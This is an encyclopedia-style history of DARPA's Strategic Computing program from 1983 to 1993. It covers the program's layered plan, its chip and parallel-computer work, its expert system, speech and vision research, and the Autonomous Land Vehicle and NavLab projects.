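# Strategic Computing, DARPA's layered plan for machine intelligence, 1983 to 1993

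## The 1983 plan and the logic of its layers

Strategic Computing (SC) was a research program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 1983 to 1993, at a cost of about $1 billion. It aimed to build intelligent machines that could see, follow speech, reason and plan well enough to drive a vehicle across country or advise an admiral in battle. DARPA planned to develop chips, computer designs, artificial intelligence (AI) software and military applications together, scheduling each to supply what the others needed. Several parts of the program succeeded, but it did not produce the intelligent machines it was meant to build. It is unrelated to the National Strategic Computing Initiative of 2015.

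The Eisenhower administration created DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. By the 1970s the agency funded risky research and passed the promising results to the armed services or to industry. In 1981 it had a staff of 147 and a budget of $576 million. Most of its money had always gone to ordnance and aerospace, and computer science had historically received about 10 percent, according to *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), an assessment in *Communications of the ACM*. Through its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), DARPA had used that share to fund the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and much of the AI research at a few favored universities.

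In the fall of 1981 Japan unveiled its Fifth Generation program, a national effort to build powerful computers for AI, with machine translation among its main attractions. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan was about to take over a technology invented in the United States, and Congress listened. DARPA's leaders were less worried. After visiting Japan, they thought the Japanese were behind and had chosen the wrong technical path, but they readily cited the threat when they asked for money. Money was also easier to get than it had been for years, because the Reagan administration was expanding defense spending at a rate unprecedented in peacetime. DARPA's budget rose from $675 million in fiscal 1982 to a planned $997 million for fiscal 1985.

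AI looked ready because of the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a body of stored knowledge. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, explained in *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) that builders of these systems keep the rules and facts in a "knowledge base", separate from the program's logic. By 1983 such programs could diagnose illnesses, interpret measurements from oil wells and help maintain locomotives.

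DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (October 1983), uses a story from a recent conflict to show why the separation mattered. One side had a radar meant to follow any maneuver an aircraft could make. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent its planes in groups of four that fanned out as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group and lost all four. Programmers at home wrote a fix and flew it to the front, but even as a crash program this took several days. The planners argued that people could change a knowledge base much faster, and that the machine could also explain how it had reached its decisions.

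### The pyramid

The plan's central diagram is a stack of layers, usually called the pyramid. Infrastructure is the bottom layer. DARPA intended to buy 25 to 40 Lisp machines a year (workstations specialized for Lisp, the main programming language of AI), widen the computer networks, and let designers send chip layouts electronically to a factory. Another service would assemble a complete multiprocessor computer from its initial design within a few months. Common protocols would let a speech module from one laboratory work with a database from another. Infrastructure mainly helped researchers working on the layers above run experiments faster.

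The next layer was microelectronics. The plan relied mainly on silicon, but new pilot lines, each processing at least 100 wafers a week, would make chips from gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that tolerates about a hundred times more radiation than silicon. This layer was meant to give the computer designers circuits that were small, fast and power-efficient enough to use outside the laboratory.

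Most computers of the day had a single processor, and DARPA expected better circuits to speed them up by at most 20 to 30 percent a year. Over ten years that compounds to a gain of roughly 6 to 14 times, far below what the applications required. The architecture layer therefore relied on parallelism, the use of many processors at once. DARPA wanted signal processors for raw sensor data, symbolic processors for reasoning, and "multi-function" machines with as many as 1,000 processors. It planned to fund six to eight prototypes of the multi-function machines, compare them, and continue with two or three.

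The intelligent functions of vision, speech, natural language and expert systems would run on this hardware, and each had dated targets. Speech software was to recognize 100 words from a known speaker in a noisy cockpit by 1986, and any speaker's sentences, drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary, by 1992. The planners estimated that the 10,000-word system would need about 20 billion instructions a second. Expert systems were to grow to 30,000 rules.

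DARPA grouped these AI functions with chips and architectures under one label, the technology base. It treated AI software, like faster processors, as a resource that many different users would draw on. The applications sat above the technology base, one for each armed service: an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" to help Air Force pilots in combat, and a battle management system for a Navy carrier group. The overall goal, at the top, was a broad base of machine intelligence technology for national security and economic strength.

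DARPA was less sure how general the AI layer could be than the drawing suggests. In one chapter it described speech and vision as functions that researchers could develop independently of any application, but said that planning and reasoning, "as done for example using expert systems", had to be designed for each one. Later in the document, the planners expected expert system technology to be largely generic. If the earlier passage was right, much of the AI layer would have to be rebuilt for each new application.

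### Push and pull

Two men with different approaches to directing research shaped the program. Robert Kahn had directed IPTO since 1979 and had done important work on computer networks. He favored technology push, which meant funding general capabilities first and letting applications follow from what proved possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from July 1981, had worked in industry and run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. He favored demand pull, which meant choosing the applications first and letting their requirements set the research agenda.

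Kahn liked to compare research with the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have said in advance what they would find. Cooper replied that a phrase like "technology base" meant nothing to the people who would vote on the funding. He had sounded out members of Congress, and they wanted a clear payoff. *Computer technology*, a later review of the program's history, observes that the military services also had limited tolerance for research without a close link to foreseeable weapons.

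Both men's positions are hard to dismiss. A funder with no target cannot easily tell slow progress from none. But a target fixed too early becomes what people in the program came to call a point solution, a single application specified in advance that research must reach by a set date. Researchers can then use up their budget pursuing it while better approaches go unexplored.

The plan's successive drafts show this struggle. Kahn's draft of May 1983, titled "Strategic Computing and Survivability", already made concessions to Cooper. It named three military applications, though mainly for a second phase, and gave them $130.5 million of the $689 million proposed for the first phase. It set dates for its machine speed goals, but not for most of its AI goals. In the draft's diagram, Kahn placed a new class of "super intelligent" computers and the technology base itself above the applications,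 and above those, new military capabilities that nobody could yet specify.

Cooper was still dissatisfied. While Kahn was in the hospital for surgery, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a chip design specialist recently recruited from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, to rewrite the plan. Conway and a small team narrowed twelve areas of AI to four, replaced an underwater vehicle with a land vehicle, and brought the applications forward. Kahn found the result inflammatory, but he agreed to supply the timelines on condition that no author's name appeared. He asked leading researchers to predict what their fields could do in five or ten years with enough money.

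The October text reverses the argument. DARPA now wrote, "Applications drive requirements of intelligent functions." The functions in turn drive the requirements of architectures, which drive those of microelectronics and infrastructure. Capabilities were still supposed to build from the lower layers up. Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA tried to combine the two directions by deriving application goals from credible technology and then using those goals to push the technology further.

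The plan also included a set of timelines running from 1984 to 1993, with separate charts for the applications, the AI functions, the hardware and the infrastructure. These committed DARPA to much more than the pyramid did, because the pyramid has no dates. If speech recognition came three years late, it could still serve whatever users appeared, but on the timelines the same delay would leave a scheduled demonstration without one of its parts. DARPA saw the difficulty and warned readers not to treat the charts as a closed "PERT" chart, a scheduling tool the Navy had used for its Polaris missile submarines. The agency said it was planning a "technology envelope" and would take up opportunities as they came.

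### The land vehicle in numbers

Readers could test the plan's logic by following one chain of requirements down through the layers, and DARPA suggested the land vehicle's vision system as an example. The vehicle would travel up to 50 km cross-country on a reconnaissance mission, at speeds up to 60 km/h. It would plan a route from digital terrain data, revise it using sensor data, avoid obstacles, fix its position from landmarks, and on arrival identify targets and report back. The planners estimated the computing this would take by scaling up from laboratory experiments.

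| | Needed for the vehicle | Available in 1983 | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the navigation expert system | about 6,500 | about 2,000 | about 3 times |
| Rules fired per second | 7,000 | 50 to 100 | 70 to 140 times |
| Instructions per second for vision | 10 to 100 billion | 30 to 40 million | 250 to 3,300 times |

A rule "fires" when the program examines it and acts on it in a particular situation, and one firing could take tens of thousands of instructions. Navigation, the lighter task, would have required 7,000 firings a second. Even at 10,000 instructions each, that comes to 70 million instructions a second, about twice what the most powerful conventional computers could execute.

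Vision needed much more computing. DARPA described a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved down a corridor. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers a meter in 0.06 seconds, so the same program would have to run 15,000 times faster, and open country is harder to interpret than a corridor. A calculation like this may explain why the plan contains two estimates. The estimate in the vehicle section is 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, but the one in the vision section, eleven pages later, is a trillion operations a second to meet the vehicle's long-range objectives. The trillion figure is at least 10,000 times what a machine of reasonable cost could then do.

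The computers had to fit in the vehicle, taking up no more than 6 to 15 cubic feet, weighing no more than 200 to 500 pounds, and drawing less than a kilowatt, including cooling. The planners estimated that this meant a reduction of between ten and ten thousand times from existing systems, on top of the gain in speed.

The plan then set targets for each layer. Vision software was to recognize simple terrain by 1986, match landmarks to maps by 1988, handle obstacles in complex terrain by 1990 and carry out reconnaissance in a changing scene by 1992. The architecture group was to deliver a signal processor capable of a billion operations a second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of the decade. DARPA wrote that fitting such power into a vehicle would eventually require devices a tenth the size of those in production, and the fabrication techniques it had in mind were still in basic research.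 A demonstration in 1992 thus depended on software written for a computer that did not yet exist, and the final compact version of that computer depended on those techniques.

### Money and coordination

DARPA budgeted $50 million for fiscal 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It based the program's scale partly on the number of researchers it wanted. The plan called for about ten new research communities in computing technology and five to ten in applications, each with at least 100 professionals.

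Although applications were supposed to pull the technology forward from the start, most of the money in the first three years was to go where Kahn had wanted it, into the technology base. The base would get $159 million of the $295 million total and infrastructure $79 million, together about four-fifths. Applications would get $48 million, or 16 percent. Their share had been higher, at 19 percent, in Kahn's May draft, even though that draft was reluctant about applications. The planners were not being inconsistent, because spending on applications was due to rise in the late 1980s.

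The planners relied chiefly on timelines to coordinate the program. They had "interlocked" these so that each function was due when an application needed it, and each machine was due when a function needed it. A senior review group from the services, industry and the universities would meet quarterly, and panels and working groups would cover particular subjects. The plan also called for electronic mail and a way for contractors to view the evolving schedule from their own terminals. Planners would use standard test programs to decide which of the competing computers to keep funding.

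These arrangements would show when a component was late, but not what the designers of an application should do about it. An engineer starting on the land vehicle in 1985 had to choose a computer. With one already on sale, the vehicle could run, but the project would do little to drive the development of new architectures. Waiting for the new machine meant having nothing to test software on, and designing for its promised performance meant depending on the success of someone else's research. According to a summer draft of the plan, success would depend on technological breakthroughs, which can't be scheduled. For speech in the cockpit, DARPA did propose to begin with off-the-shelf hardware and develop compact equipment later. It offered no general rule for moving from one to the other, or for deciding whose plans should change when a layer fell behind.

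It was also unclear who would decide. The plan made IPTO the lead office but gave significant responsibilities to other offices. Kahn regarded SC as his office's program, while Conway understood it as a program for the whole agency. SC had no unified leadership through the first half of 1984. In July, Cooper moved it into his own office.

### Early critics

Some of the first objections concerned priorities. In March 1984 Emma Rothschild, who taught at MIT, cited the program in the *New York Review of Books* as an example of misdirected economic and budgetary policy, according to Newman's post to an online AI discussion group, *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books* (1984). DARPA had invited that argument by promising enormous commercial markets as well as weapons.

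The most sustained criticism came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of discussions about computers and nuclear war at Xerox's Palo Alto center. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman set out its case in an article reprinted in Computers and People (1985). They objected that DARPA was extending the role of computers to military decisions and justifying this by the speed and unpredictability of modern war. They argued that unpredictability was a reason to keep such decisions away from computers, because any computer system, with or without AI, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations.

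The radar story partly supports them. An expert system would have made the repair quicker, since people could have edited rules instead of rewriting a program, but somebody would still have had to notice the trick and think of the answer. DARPA's example supports the case for software that people can revise easily, but not for a machine that adapts by itself to an enemy's surprises.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman also disliked that the plan tied computer science to military objectives instead of letting researchers follow their own course. The military had been the main supporter of American AI research since around 1960, but it began connecting the work to specific products only in the 1980s, according to *Computing, research, and war*, a later article by two computer scientists.

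Supporters saw the same feature as a virtue. The Defense Science Board task force, reporting in December 1984, called DARPA "absolutely right" to use three specific problems both to push the technology forward and to measure it. In its plan, DARPA justified autonomy on the grounds that battles already moved too fast for unaided people and that machines would free humans to set objectives and make the important judgments. This argument is fair for the pilot's associate but less so for missile defense, where the planners themselves expected almost complete reliance on automated systems.

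The task force's endorsement came with a warning about cost. The Defense Science Board noted that a laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to respond, while a life-or-death application would need 10,000 rules and an answer in one second. Writing those rules might cost more than everything else combined, because it required a full understanding of the human behavior the machine was to imitate. Members also disagreed about how soon any of the applications could be ready. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, feared that able young scientists would waste their best years on problems that were not yet ready to be solved. Robert Everett, president of the defense research company MITRE, doubted that computing power was the main shortage. He thought the military first needed a much better understanding of the problems it wanted computers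 to solve.

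## Chips, parallel computers and AI software, 1984 to 1990

Between 1984 and 1990 DARPA obtained much of the computing power it had asked for, so researchers could see whether power had been the main shortage, which Everett doubted. Faster machines helped speech recognition a good deal but did much less for vision and expert systems, which the plan's applications depended on most.

### Making chips

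The most dependable part of SC was MOSIS, a chip-making service for researchers that had opened in January 1981, before SC began. A single production run cost $50,000 to $60,000, far more than most university groups could pay, and factory owners had little reason to make other people's designs cheaply. MOSIS staff at the University of Southern California collected designs over the ARPANET, packed many onto the same wafers and hired a commercial factory for the run. By the late 1980s a researcher could buy a chip 7 mm on a side for $258 and have it in about two months.

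MOSIS relied on design rules that Lynn Conway had worked out with Carver Mead of Caltech before she came to DARPA. The rules expressed every dimension as a multiple of one unit, λ. Neighboring strips of metal, for instance, had to be at least 3λ apart. When factories learned to make finer features, λ shrank and the same layout still worked. MOSIS staff also made extra copies of chips to allow for defects. If they expected 40 percent of the copies to fail, they made three, since the chance of all three failing was 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent.

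MOSIS handled more than 12,000 projects during the 1980s, including early versions of the processors in Sun's workstations and experimental chips for many of SC's parallel computers. Computer designers in the layer above could clearly use it. Its main failure was a delay in miniaturization. MOSIS had planned to offer features of 1.25 microns (millionths of a meter) in 1983 but could not until 1988.

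The rest of the microelectronics layer nearly disappeared. Cooper transferred DARPA's missile defense research to the new Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's program for shooting down incoming missiles, and most of the gallium arsenide work went with it. This saved DARPA money but removed the layer's main project. By the end of fiscal 1986, microelectronics accounted for only 4 percent of SC spending.

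The transfer probably did less harm than this suggests. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a later history of the program, points out that gallium arsenide is still a niche material despite decades of commercial incentive to replace silicon.

### Many processors at once

A conventional computer fetches instructions and data from memory one after another, so a fast processor spends much of its time waiting. Supercomputer builders had gained speed by packing circuits closer together and running them faster, but this produced so much heat that the Cray-2 had to be filled with liquid coolant. Kahn thought intelligent software would need a thousandfold increase in computing power, and he did not expect to get it from a single processor.

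Stephen Squires, who came to DARPA from the National Security Agency in August 1983, ran the architecture program. He had studied ILLIAC IV, a parallel computer DARPA had funded from 1966. Its builders had tried new processors, memory, storage and circuit boards all at once. The cost rose from $8 million to $31 million, and the machine delivered a twentieth of the expected performance. Squires wanted each project to depend on only one new technology if possible. He gave many designs a small amount of money at first and dropped those that made little progress.

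He did not always keep to this rule. Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Massachusetts, designed a machine called Monarch with custom processors, switches, memory controllers and circuit boards. The machine also needed finer chips than MOSIS could yet supply. BBN added to the cost by giving the processors more power than DARPA had specified. It abandoned the project in 1989.

The Connection Machine was the program's showpiece. Danny Hillis, a graduate student in AI at MIT, proposed it in 1981, and DARPA later funded his company, Thinking Machines. The machine had 65,536 slow, simple processors, each of which handled one bit at a time and had its own small memory. Each chip held 16 processors and a router that passed messages to other chips.

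An ordinary computer controlled the machine by broadcasting one instruction at a time, which all the processors carried out together on their own data. For example, an image of 256 by 256 pixels had exactly one pixel for each processor. To smooth the image, each processor collected the brightness values of its neighbors, averaged them with its own and stored the result. A conventional machine would have had to repeat the calculation 65,536 times.

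Hillis similarly wanted each processor to hold a fact or a concept, with messages following the links between them, so that the machine could search a large body of knowledge all at once. The machine was well suited to such searches, but an expert system also has to reason in chains, and a rule that depends on another rule's conclusion has to wait for it. Different rules may also need different operations, but the Connection Machine could broadcast only one instruction at a time, so processors that did not need that instruction sat idle.

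Many numerical problems fit the machine much better. To simulate a moving fluid, a program applies the same equations at millions of points, and the calculation at each point mostly uses information from nearby points. Computers whose processors ran separate programs, such as BBN's Butterfly, were more flexible, but programmers had to divide each problem themselves.

DARPA did not intend its early parallel computers for science. It barred hardware for floating-point arithmetic, the kind scientists use, partly because AI did not need it and partly to avoid alarming Cray and other manufacturers. Researchers used the Connection Machine to model fluid flow anyway, and by 1987 Squires was drafting a plan that put scientific computing first.

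Thinking Machines finished a prototype of the Connection Machine with 16,000 processors in May 1985, six weeks early, and the full machine by the end of that year. By the summer of 1987 the company had sold a dozen, about half of them to DARPA, but many of the machines it sold over the years seem to have sat idle for lack of software. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994.

Most AI researchers, meanwhile, worked on Lisp machines. At the researchers' request, DARPA had spent more than $8 million on these by the end of 1985. A few months later, it found that researchers preferred general-purpose workstations from Sun, which could also run Lisp programs and cost a third or a quarter as much. The market for Lisp machines soon collapsed, which hurt the companies writing expert system software for them.

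### The generic expert system

The planners' greatest hope for AI was a reusable reasoning program. Researchers at Stanford had already taken a step toward one. In the 1970s they built MYCIN, an expert system that diagnosed infections. Its medical rules were separate from its logic, so the researchers could remove the rules and keep the rest as a shell, which they called EMYCIN. An engineer could fill it with rules about another subject without writing a new program.

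But even an empty shell contains decisions about how to reason. EMYCIN had a fixed way of drawing conclusions and representing knowledge. A method that works for diagnosis may be little help to an admiral comparing several possible battles. DARPA wanted one shell general enough for all its military applications. Historians later called this a generic expert system. Saul Amarel, who succeeded Kahn as head of DARPA's computing office, considered the phrase a contradiction, because expertise is always in a particular subject. One can reply that people learn general skills, such as deductive logic, and then apply them to a particular field.

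DARPA also needed to save labor. MYCIN's builders had taken about 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, the 30,000 rules in DARPA's plan would have taken more than 1,200 person-years.

In 1984 DARPA gave the task to two small California companies, both connected with Edward Feigenbaum. Teknowledge received $1.8 million at first to develop a system called ABE. IntelliCorp received $1.3 million to extend KEE, its Knowledge Engineering Environment, which was descended from EMYCIN. IntelliCorp promised that its new tool would:

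- record which conclusions depended on which assumptions, and withdraw them if an assumption failed ("truth maintenance");
- examine several hypothetical situations side by side;
- let an object inherit the properties of its class, and use default assumptions when information was missing;
- plan its own work, taking shortcuts when it found them;
- let separate programs cooperate through a "blackboard", a shared store where each posts its results;
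- divide a problem among different parts of the system;
- explain how it had reached its conclusions.

Researchers had worked on all of these abilities before, but nobody had put them into one program. Combining them is difficult because each ability affects how the others must work. For example, one program might post on the blackboard that a bridge is intact, and another might plan a route across it. The system must then withdraw the route only in the hypothetical situations where the bridge is destroyed. Every program therefore has to record its assumptions in a form the others can use.

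Participants in the program knew about such problems early on. DARPA's contractors met in California in April 1986 to show their progress, and Baumann (1986) collected their papers in *Expert Systems Workshop*. In one of them, Glenn Abrett and Mark Burstein of BBN wrote that systems with several ways of representing knowledge needed to check consistency between those representations as well as within each one. They called very large knowledge bases "a practical impossibility with current technology".

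Teknowledge intended ABE, short for A Better Environment, to connect separate components, including ones other people had already built, so that it could avoid writing one enormous reasoning program (Hayes-Roth, Davidson and colleagues, 1991, *Frameworks for developing intelligent systems*). At the 1986 meeting, the company showed a system that monitored a plan for assumptions that were no longer true and then repaired the plan. The ABE team used the same basic structure for air strikes and personal travel, with new definitions of the actions and situations for each.

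This was real reuse, though both examples involved repairing plans and engineers still had to adapt the system to each one. According to the team's report, which Baumann included, ABE ran only on Lisp workstations. The team left speed improvements, versions for other computers and support for running across several machines to a second phase.

DARPA renewed both contracts in 1986, but neither company produced the general tool. ABE was late and lacked much of what Teknowledge had promised. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work, concluded that for the near term human developers would have to supply the intelligence needed to fit the components together. IntelliCorp added several of the promised abilities to KEE, including hypothetical situations and explanations. But after the company's research leader, Richard Fikes, left in October 1987, the remaining researchers each worked on their own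 part and nobody made the parts fit together.

Teknowledge also had a commercial problem because General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted software in C, a language widely used on ordinary computers. Kahn had promised support for C in his draft plan of May 1983, but DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on translating ABE from Lisp. The company eventually paid for the conversion with other funds. The restriction helps explain why ABE sold badly, but not why it failed technically, since a C version would have had the same difficulty joining its components.

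DARPA had planned for cooperating expert systems that held 30,000 rules and fired 12,000 a second. In 1987 Hayes-Roth described a more modest goal of 10,000 rules or more. By 1992 he gave no target for speed and wrote that the field still lacked a theory of how to organize knowledge so that such systems could grow and stay intelligible. Some application builders used KEE and ABE, and ABE helped them model the pilot's associate, but they relied mostly on custom software with much less power and range than DARPA had planned. This was a retreat from the plan's goal of general software that would depend very little on any particular application.

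ABE's developers also moved toward domain-specific software. In a later project on automatic controllers, Hayes-Roth, Erman and Terry began by analyzing the particular task. They compared their approach to "other domain-specific software efforts" in *Distributed Intelligent Control and Management (DICAM) Applications and Support for Semi-Automated Development*.

### Schwartz's objection

Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He had recently written an encyclopedia article, "The Limits of Artificial Intelligence", in which he argued that AI had found no general principles by which a machine could organize its own knowledge. He thought expert systems worked because people had programmed them cleverly for narrow tasks. He expected that researchers might have to build many specialized systems, each imitating one kind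 of reasoning, in which case there was little point in paying for a generic system.

Others had warned that expectations were too high. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared the popular claims with the results of actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable tasks. Schwartz's criticism went further, because it applied to AI as a whole.

John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, disagreed with Schwartz's diagnosis. In *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy took Schwartz to be saying that AI researchers should choose sharply defined problems and find exact algorithms for them. He replied that too few of the mechanisms of intelligence correspond to mathematical problems anyone can solve. Chess programs, for example, had improved through practical discoveries, such as trying first the moves that had worked well in similar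 positions. That requires recognizing the "same" move in different positions, which an abstract mathematical model of the game does not cover.

McCarthy also thought AI programs were limited mainly because researchers did not know how to express the common sense and specialized knowledge the programs needed. MYCIN was one of his examples. He rejected the idea that the main limit was combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search.

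Under either diagnosis, faster hardware would do little for the AI software above it in the pyramid. If every step in a search offers ten choices, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. A program that lacks the concepts it needs will just reach the same inadequate answer sooner on a faster computer.

Schwartz told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp that funding for their tools would end with their current contracts, and that they had to deliver what they could by the end of fiscal 1990. He also withheld some of the money they were expecting, so it is impossible to know exactly how far they would have got. But ABE already had technical problems, and the underlying difficulty remained after the contracts ended. A later DARPA project aimed to create large, reusable stores of knowledge, and *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* (Cohen,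 Schrag and colleagues, 1998) still described a goal that included generic problem-solving strategies as "not immediately achievable".

### Speech, language and vision

Speech recognition had looked less promising than expert systems, and DARPA had stopped funding it in 1976 for lack of progress. A few years later, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT found that the sounds of speech were easier to analyze than they had thought, and SC funded the work that followed.

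The new systems treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recorded sound A, the computer looks for the sequence of words W that makes this product as large as possible:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability of hearing that sound if the speaker said those words. The second is the probability that someone would say those words at all.

DARPA's researchers estimated the first term with hidden Markov models. They divided English into 48 basic sounds, plus silence. In a typical model, each sound passes through a few states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. At every instant the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, so it can represent slow speech by staying longer in each state. Each state tends to produce certain patterns of frequencies. The computer receives only the frequencies, so the states are "hidden". Researchers could also account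 for differences between voices by training the models on recordings of many people.

The second term came from counting words in context. "Right" and "write" sound the same, so the first term cannot distinguish them. Suppose the word "turn" appears 500 times in a collection of text, and "right" follows it 60 times. The estimated probability of "right" after "turn" is 60 divided by 500, or 12 percent, while the figure for "write" would be close to zero. Short word sequences counted this way are called n-grams.

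These methods improved with more data, which gave better estimates, and with faster machines, which let a program compare more possible sentences. By the end of SC, systems could recognize a 10,000-word vocabulary in continuous speech from any speaker, as DARPA had planned. They did so with moderate background noise and a speaker under little stress, conditions a fighter pilot could not expect. *ARPA and SCI* credits this line of work with the first practical speech recognition, including later commercial dictation software.

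Work on natural language also beat the plan's targets for vocabulary and error rates. The aim was to let an officer ask, for example, how far a battle group could sail at 20 knots on its remaining fuel. A program had to turn the question into a search and a calculation, then give the answer in English. It probably helped that naval questions used a limited vocabulary and concerned facts already stored in a database. The parts of these systems that explained their reasoning or acquired new knowledge still had to be custom-built.

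Vision fell furthest short of its goals. The work of David Marr, whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982, had encouraged researchers. Marr described how a viewer could use edges, shading, texture and the differences between two eyes' images to work out the surfaces in a scene. Parallel computers suited the early stages of this process because they could look for edges in every part of an image at once.

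The next stage was to identify the objects the surfaces belonged to. Researchers hoped to match the surfaces against stored descriptions of objects such as trees and roads, but a tree looks different in every season and from every angle, and a shadow can have as sharp an edge as a ditch. Faster computers let researchers process more images, but they still had to work out how to interpret the results. Unlike the speech groups, vision researchers had no statistical method that would steadily improve with more examples. *ARPA and SCI* argues that AI at the time lacked methods that could make use of greater computing power, which describes vision well but is too broad for speech.

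DARPA lowered its expectations in a 1987 draft plan. It no longer promised reconnaissance in a changing scene by 1993, and it dropped the goal of running three-dimensional vision programs at a trillion instructions a second by 1992.

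## The military applications and the end of the program, 1984 to 1993

Slow progress in vision hurt the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) most, and DARPA had made the ALV the program's public showcase. The ALV was also the main test of demand pull, because it required more from the layers below it than any other application did. Clinton Kelly, the robotics specialist who ran the applications, deliberately set it high targets. He asked vision researchers what they could deliver and when, then added about 20 percent to their answers. The researchers objected, and DARPA settled on a schedule that they thought was too hard and Kelly thought was too easy.

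### The vehicle and its suppliers

In August 1984 DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle, for $10.6 million over 42 months. The University of Maryland was to provide a first vision system. Other universities and companies would develop better ones under a separate research program, but most of them started much later. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Rochester received their contracts in January 1985, MIT in August, and the last three contractors in 1986.

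Meanwhile DARPA had added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first planned one, so Martin Marietta had to show a working vehicle before several of its suppliers had started work. It bought most of the parts off the shelf. The ALV was a fiberglass box ten feet high on eight wheels, with a video camera on top. It carried a commercial image processor, which one of the Maryland researchers already knew well, and several small computers much like the personal computers of the time.

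The vision software found the edges of the pavement in each camera image and calculated a line of points along the center of the road. A second program compared these points with those from previous images. If they were consistent, it plotted a path; otherwise, it substituted a plausible stretch of road from stored data. A third program checked the vehicle's position against the path and steered.

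In the May demonstration, the ALV covered 1,016 meters of paved road in 1,060 seconds, 870 meters of it under visual control. The rules allowed it to drive without visual control for up to a quarter of the distance. Its software produced 238 descriptions of the road, about one every 4.5 seconds, so the vehicle traveled more than four meters between descriptions. At 60 km/h, the speed in DARPA's plan, it would have traveled about 74 meters.

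The November 1985 demonstration was harder. The ALV had to reach 10 km/h, take a sharp curve, stop at a T-intersection, turn around and drive back, all without relying on stored data. Engineers added a laser scanner to measure distances, and the software grew to at least 25,000 lines running on ten processors. The vehicle completed the course, though it often behaved erratically.

### Demonstrations against research

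Following a road proved much harder than anyone had expected. Trucks tracked dirt onto the pavement that hid its edges, and in the fall the low sun glittered on pebbles in the asphalt. Maryland's first road-following program had worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back underneath itself. The second assumed the ground was flat. The third could handle hills but not curves, and the fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

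Faster hardware would have solved that last problem, as DARPA had assumed in drawing up the pyramid, but it would not have helped much with problems that came from joining the parts together. In early 1986, engineers mounted the camera on a motor so that it could turn toward a road edge that had left its view. The navigation software reacted to the same missing edge by turning the whole vehicle. Together the two corrections went too far, and the ALV swung from side to side until it ran off the road.

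Martin Marietta had little time to look for general solutions. It began preparing for the June 1986 demonstration in December 1985 and ran more than 400 tests in the last two months. One contractor's software for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot.

DARPA had also meant the ALV to be a test bed where researchers could try out experimental vision programs. But the engineers could not spare the vehicle for software that might fail and would not help with the next demonstration. The test site, near Denver, was also far from most of the researchers. Martin Marietta's computers did not run Unix, the operating system the universities used, and the company had no connection to the ARPANET until at least late 1987.

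Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had worried about this from the start and had paid Carnegie Mellon to experiment with a small vehicle. In 1985 he supported its proposal for a larger one, the NavLab, a Chevrolet van with room for computers and the graduate students who programmed them. In early tests it moved at 10 centimeters a second. The NavLab had no public demonstrations to pass, so the researchers could work on promising methods that were still too slow for the ALV. Carnegie Mellon also agreed to combine the other groups' software into one system and pass it on to Martin Marietta.

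For a time this worked. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon gave Martin Marietta software for planning paths and detecting obstacles. In 1987 the ALV received a Warp, a parallel computer that Carnegie Mellon had designed with SC money. That summer a team from Hughes, an aerospace company, used the ALV to test its planning software. The vehicle drove across open country on a route it had chosen from a digital map, and used its sensors to avoid gullies, bushes and rocks. In November it averaged 14 km/h on the road, reached 20 km/h, and steered around plastic trash cans.

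A panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project the day after the November demonstration. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the program "too much demo-driven". He said Martin Marietta spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. Kanade was not neutral, since his university ran the rival vehicle, but the parking-lot problem supports his criticism.

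DARPA dropped the demonstration schedule and kept the ALV as a test bed. Few researchers came, and many of those who did mainly wanted to collect images to take back to their laboratories. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army, the intended user, had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle. One officer complained that the ALV was huge, slow and painted white, and would make an easy target. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

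Carnegie Mellon kept working on the NavLab. It gave up on most of the other groups' software, which was hard to integrate and seldom worked well outside the laboratory, and wrote its own. In 1988 a graduate student, Dean Pomerleau, described a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting its internal connections. SC's planners had largely discounted neural networks. According to an essay by the Good Science Project, Pomerleau trained his on about 1,200 simulated images of roads, and it learned to steer about as well as the programs his colleagues had written by hand. In 1995 a later system, which combined this approach with a model of the road, steered a NavLab vehicle for 98 percent of a drive from Washington to San Diego.

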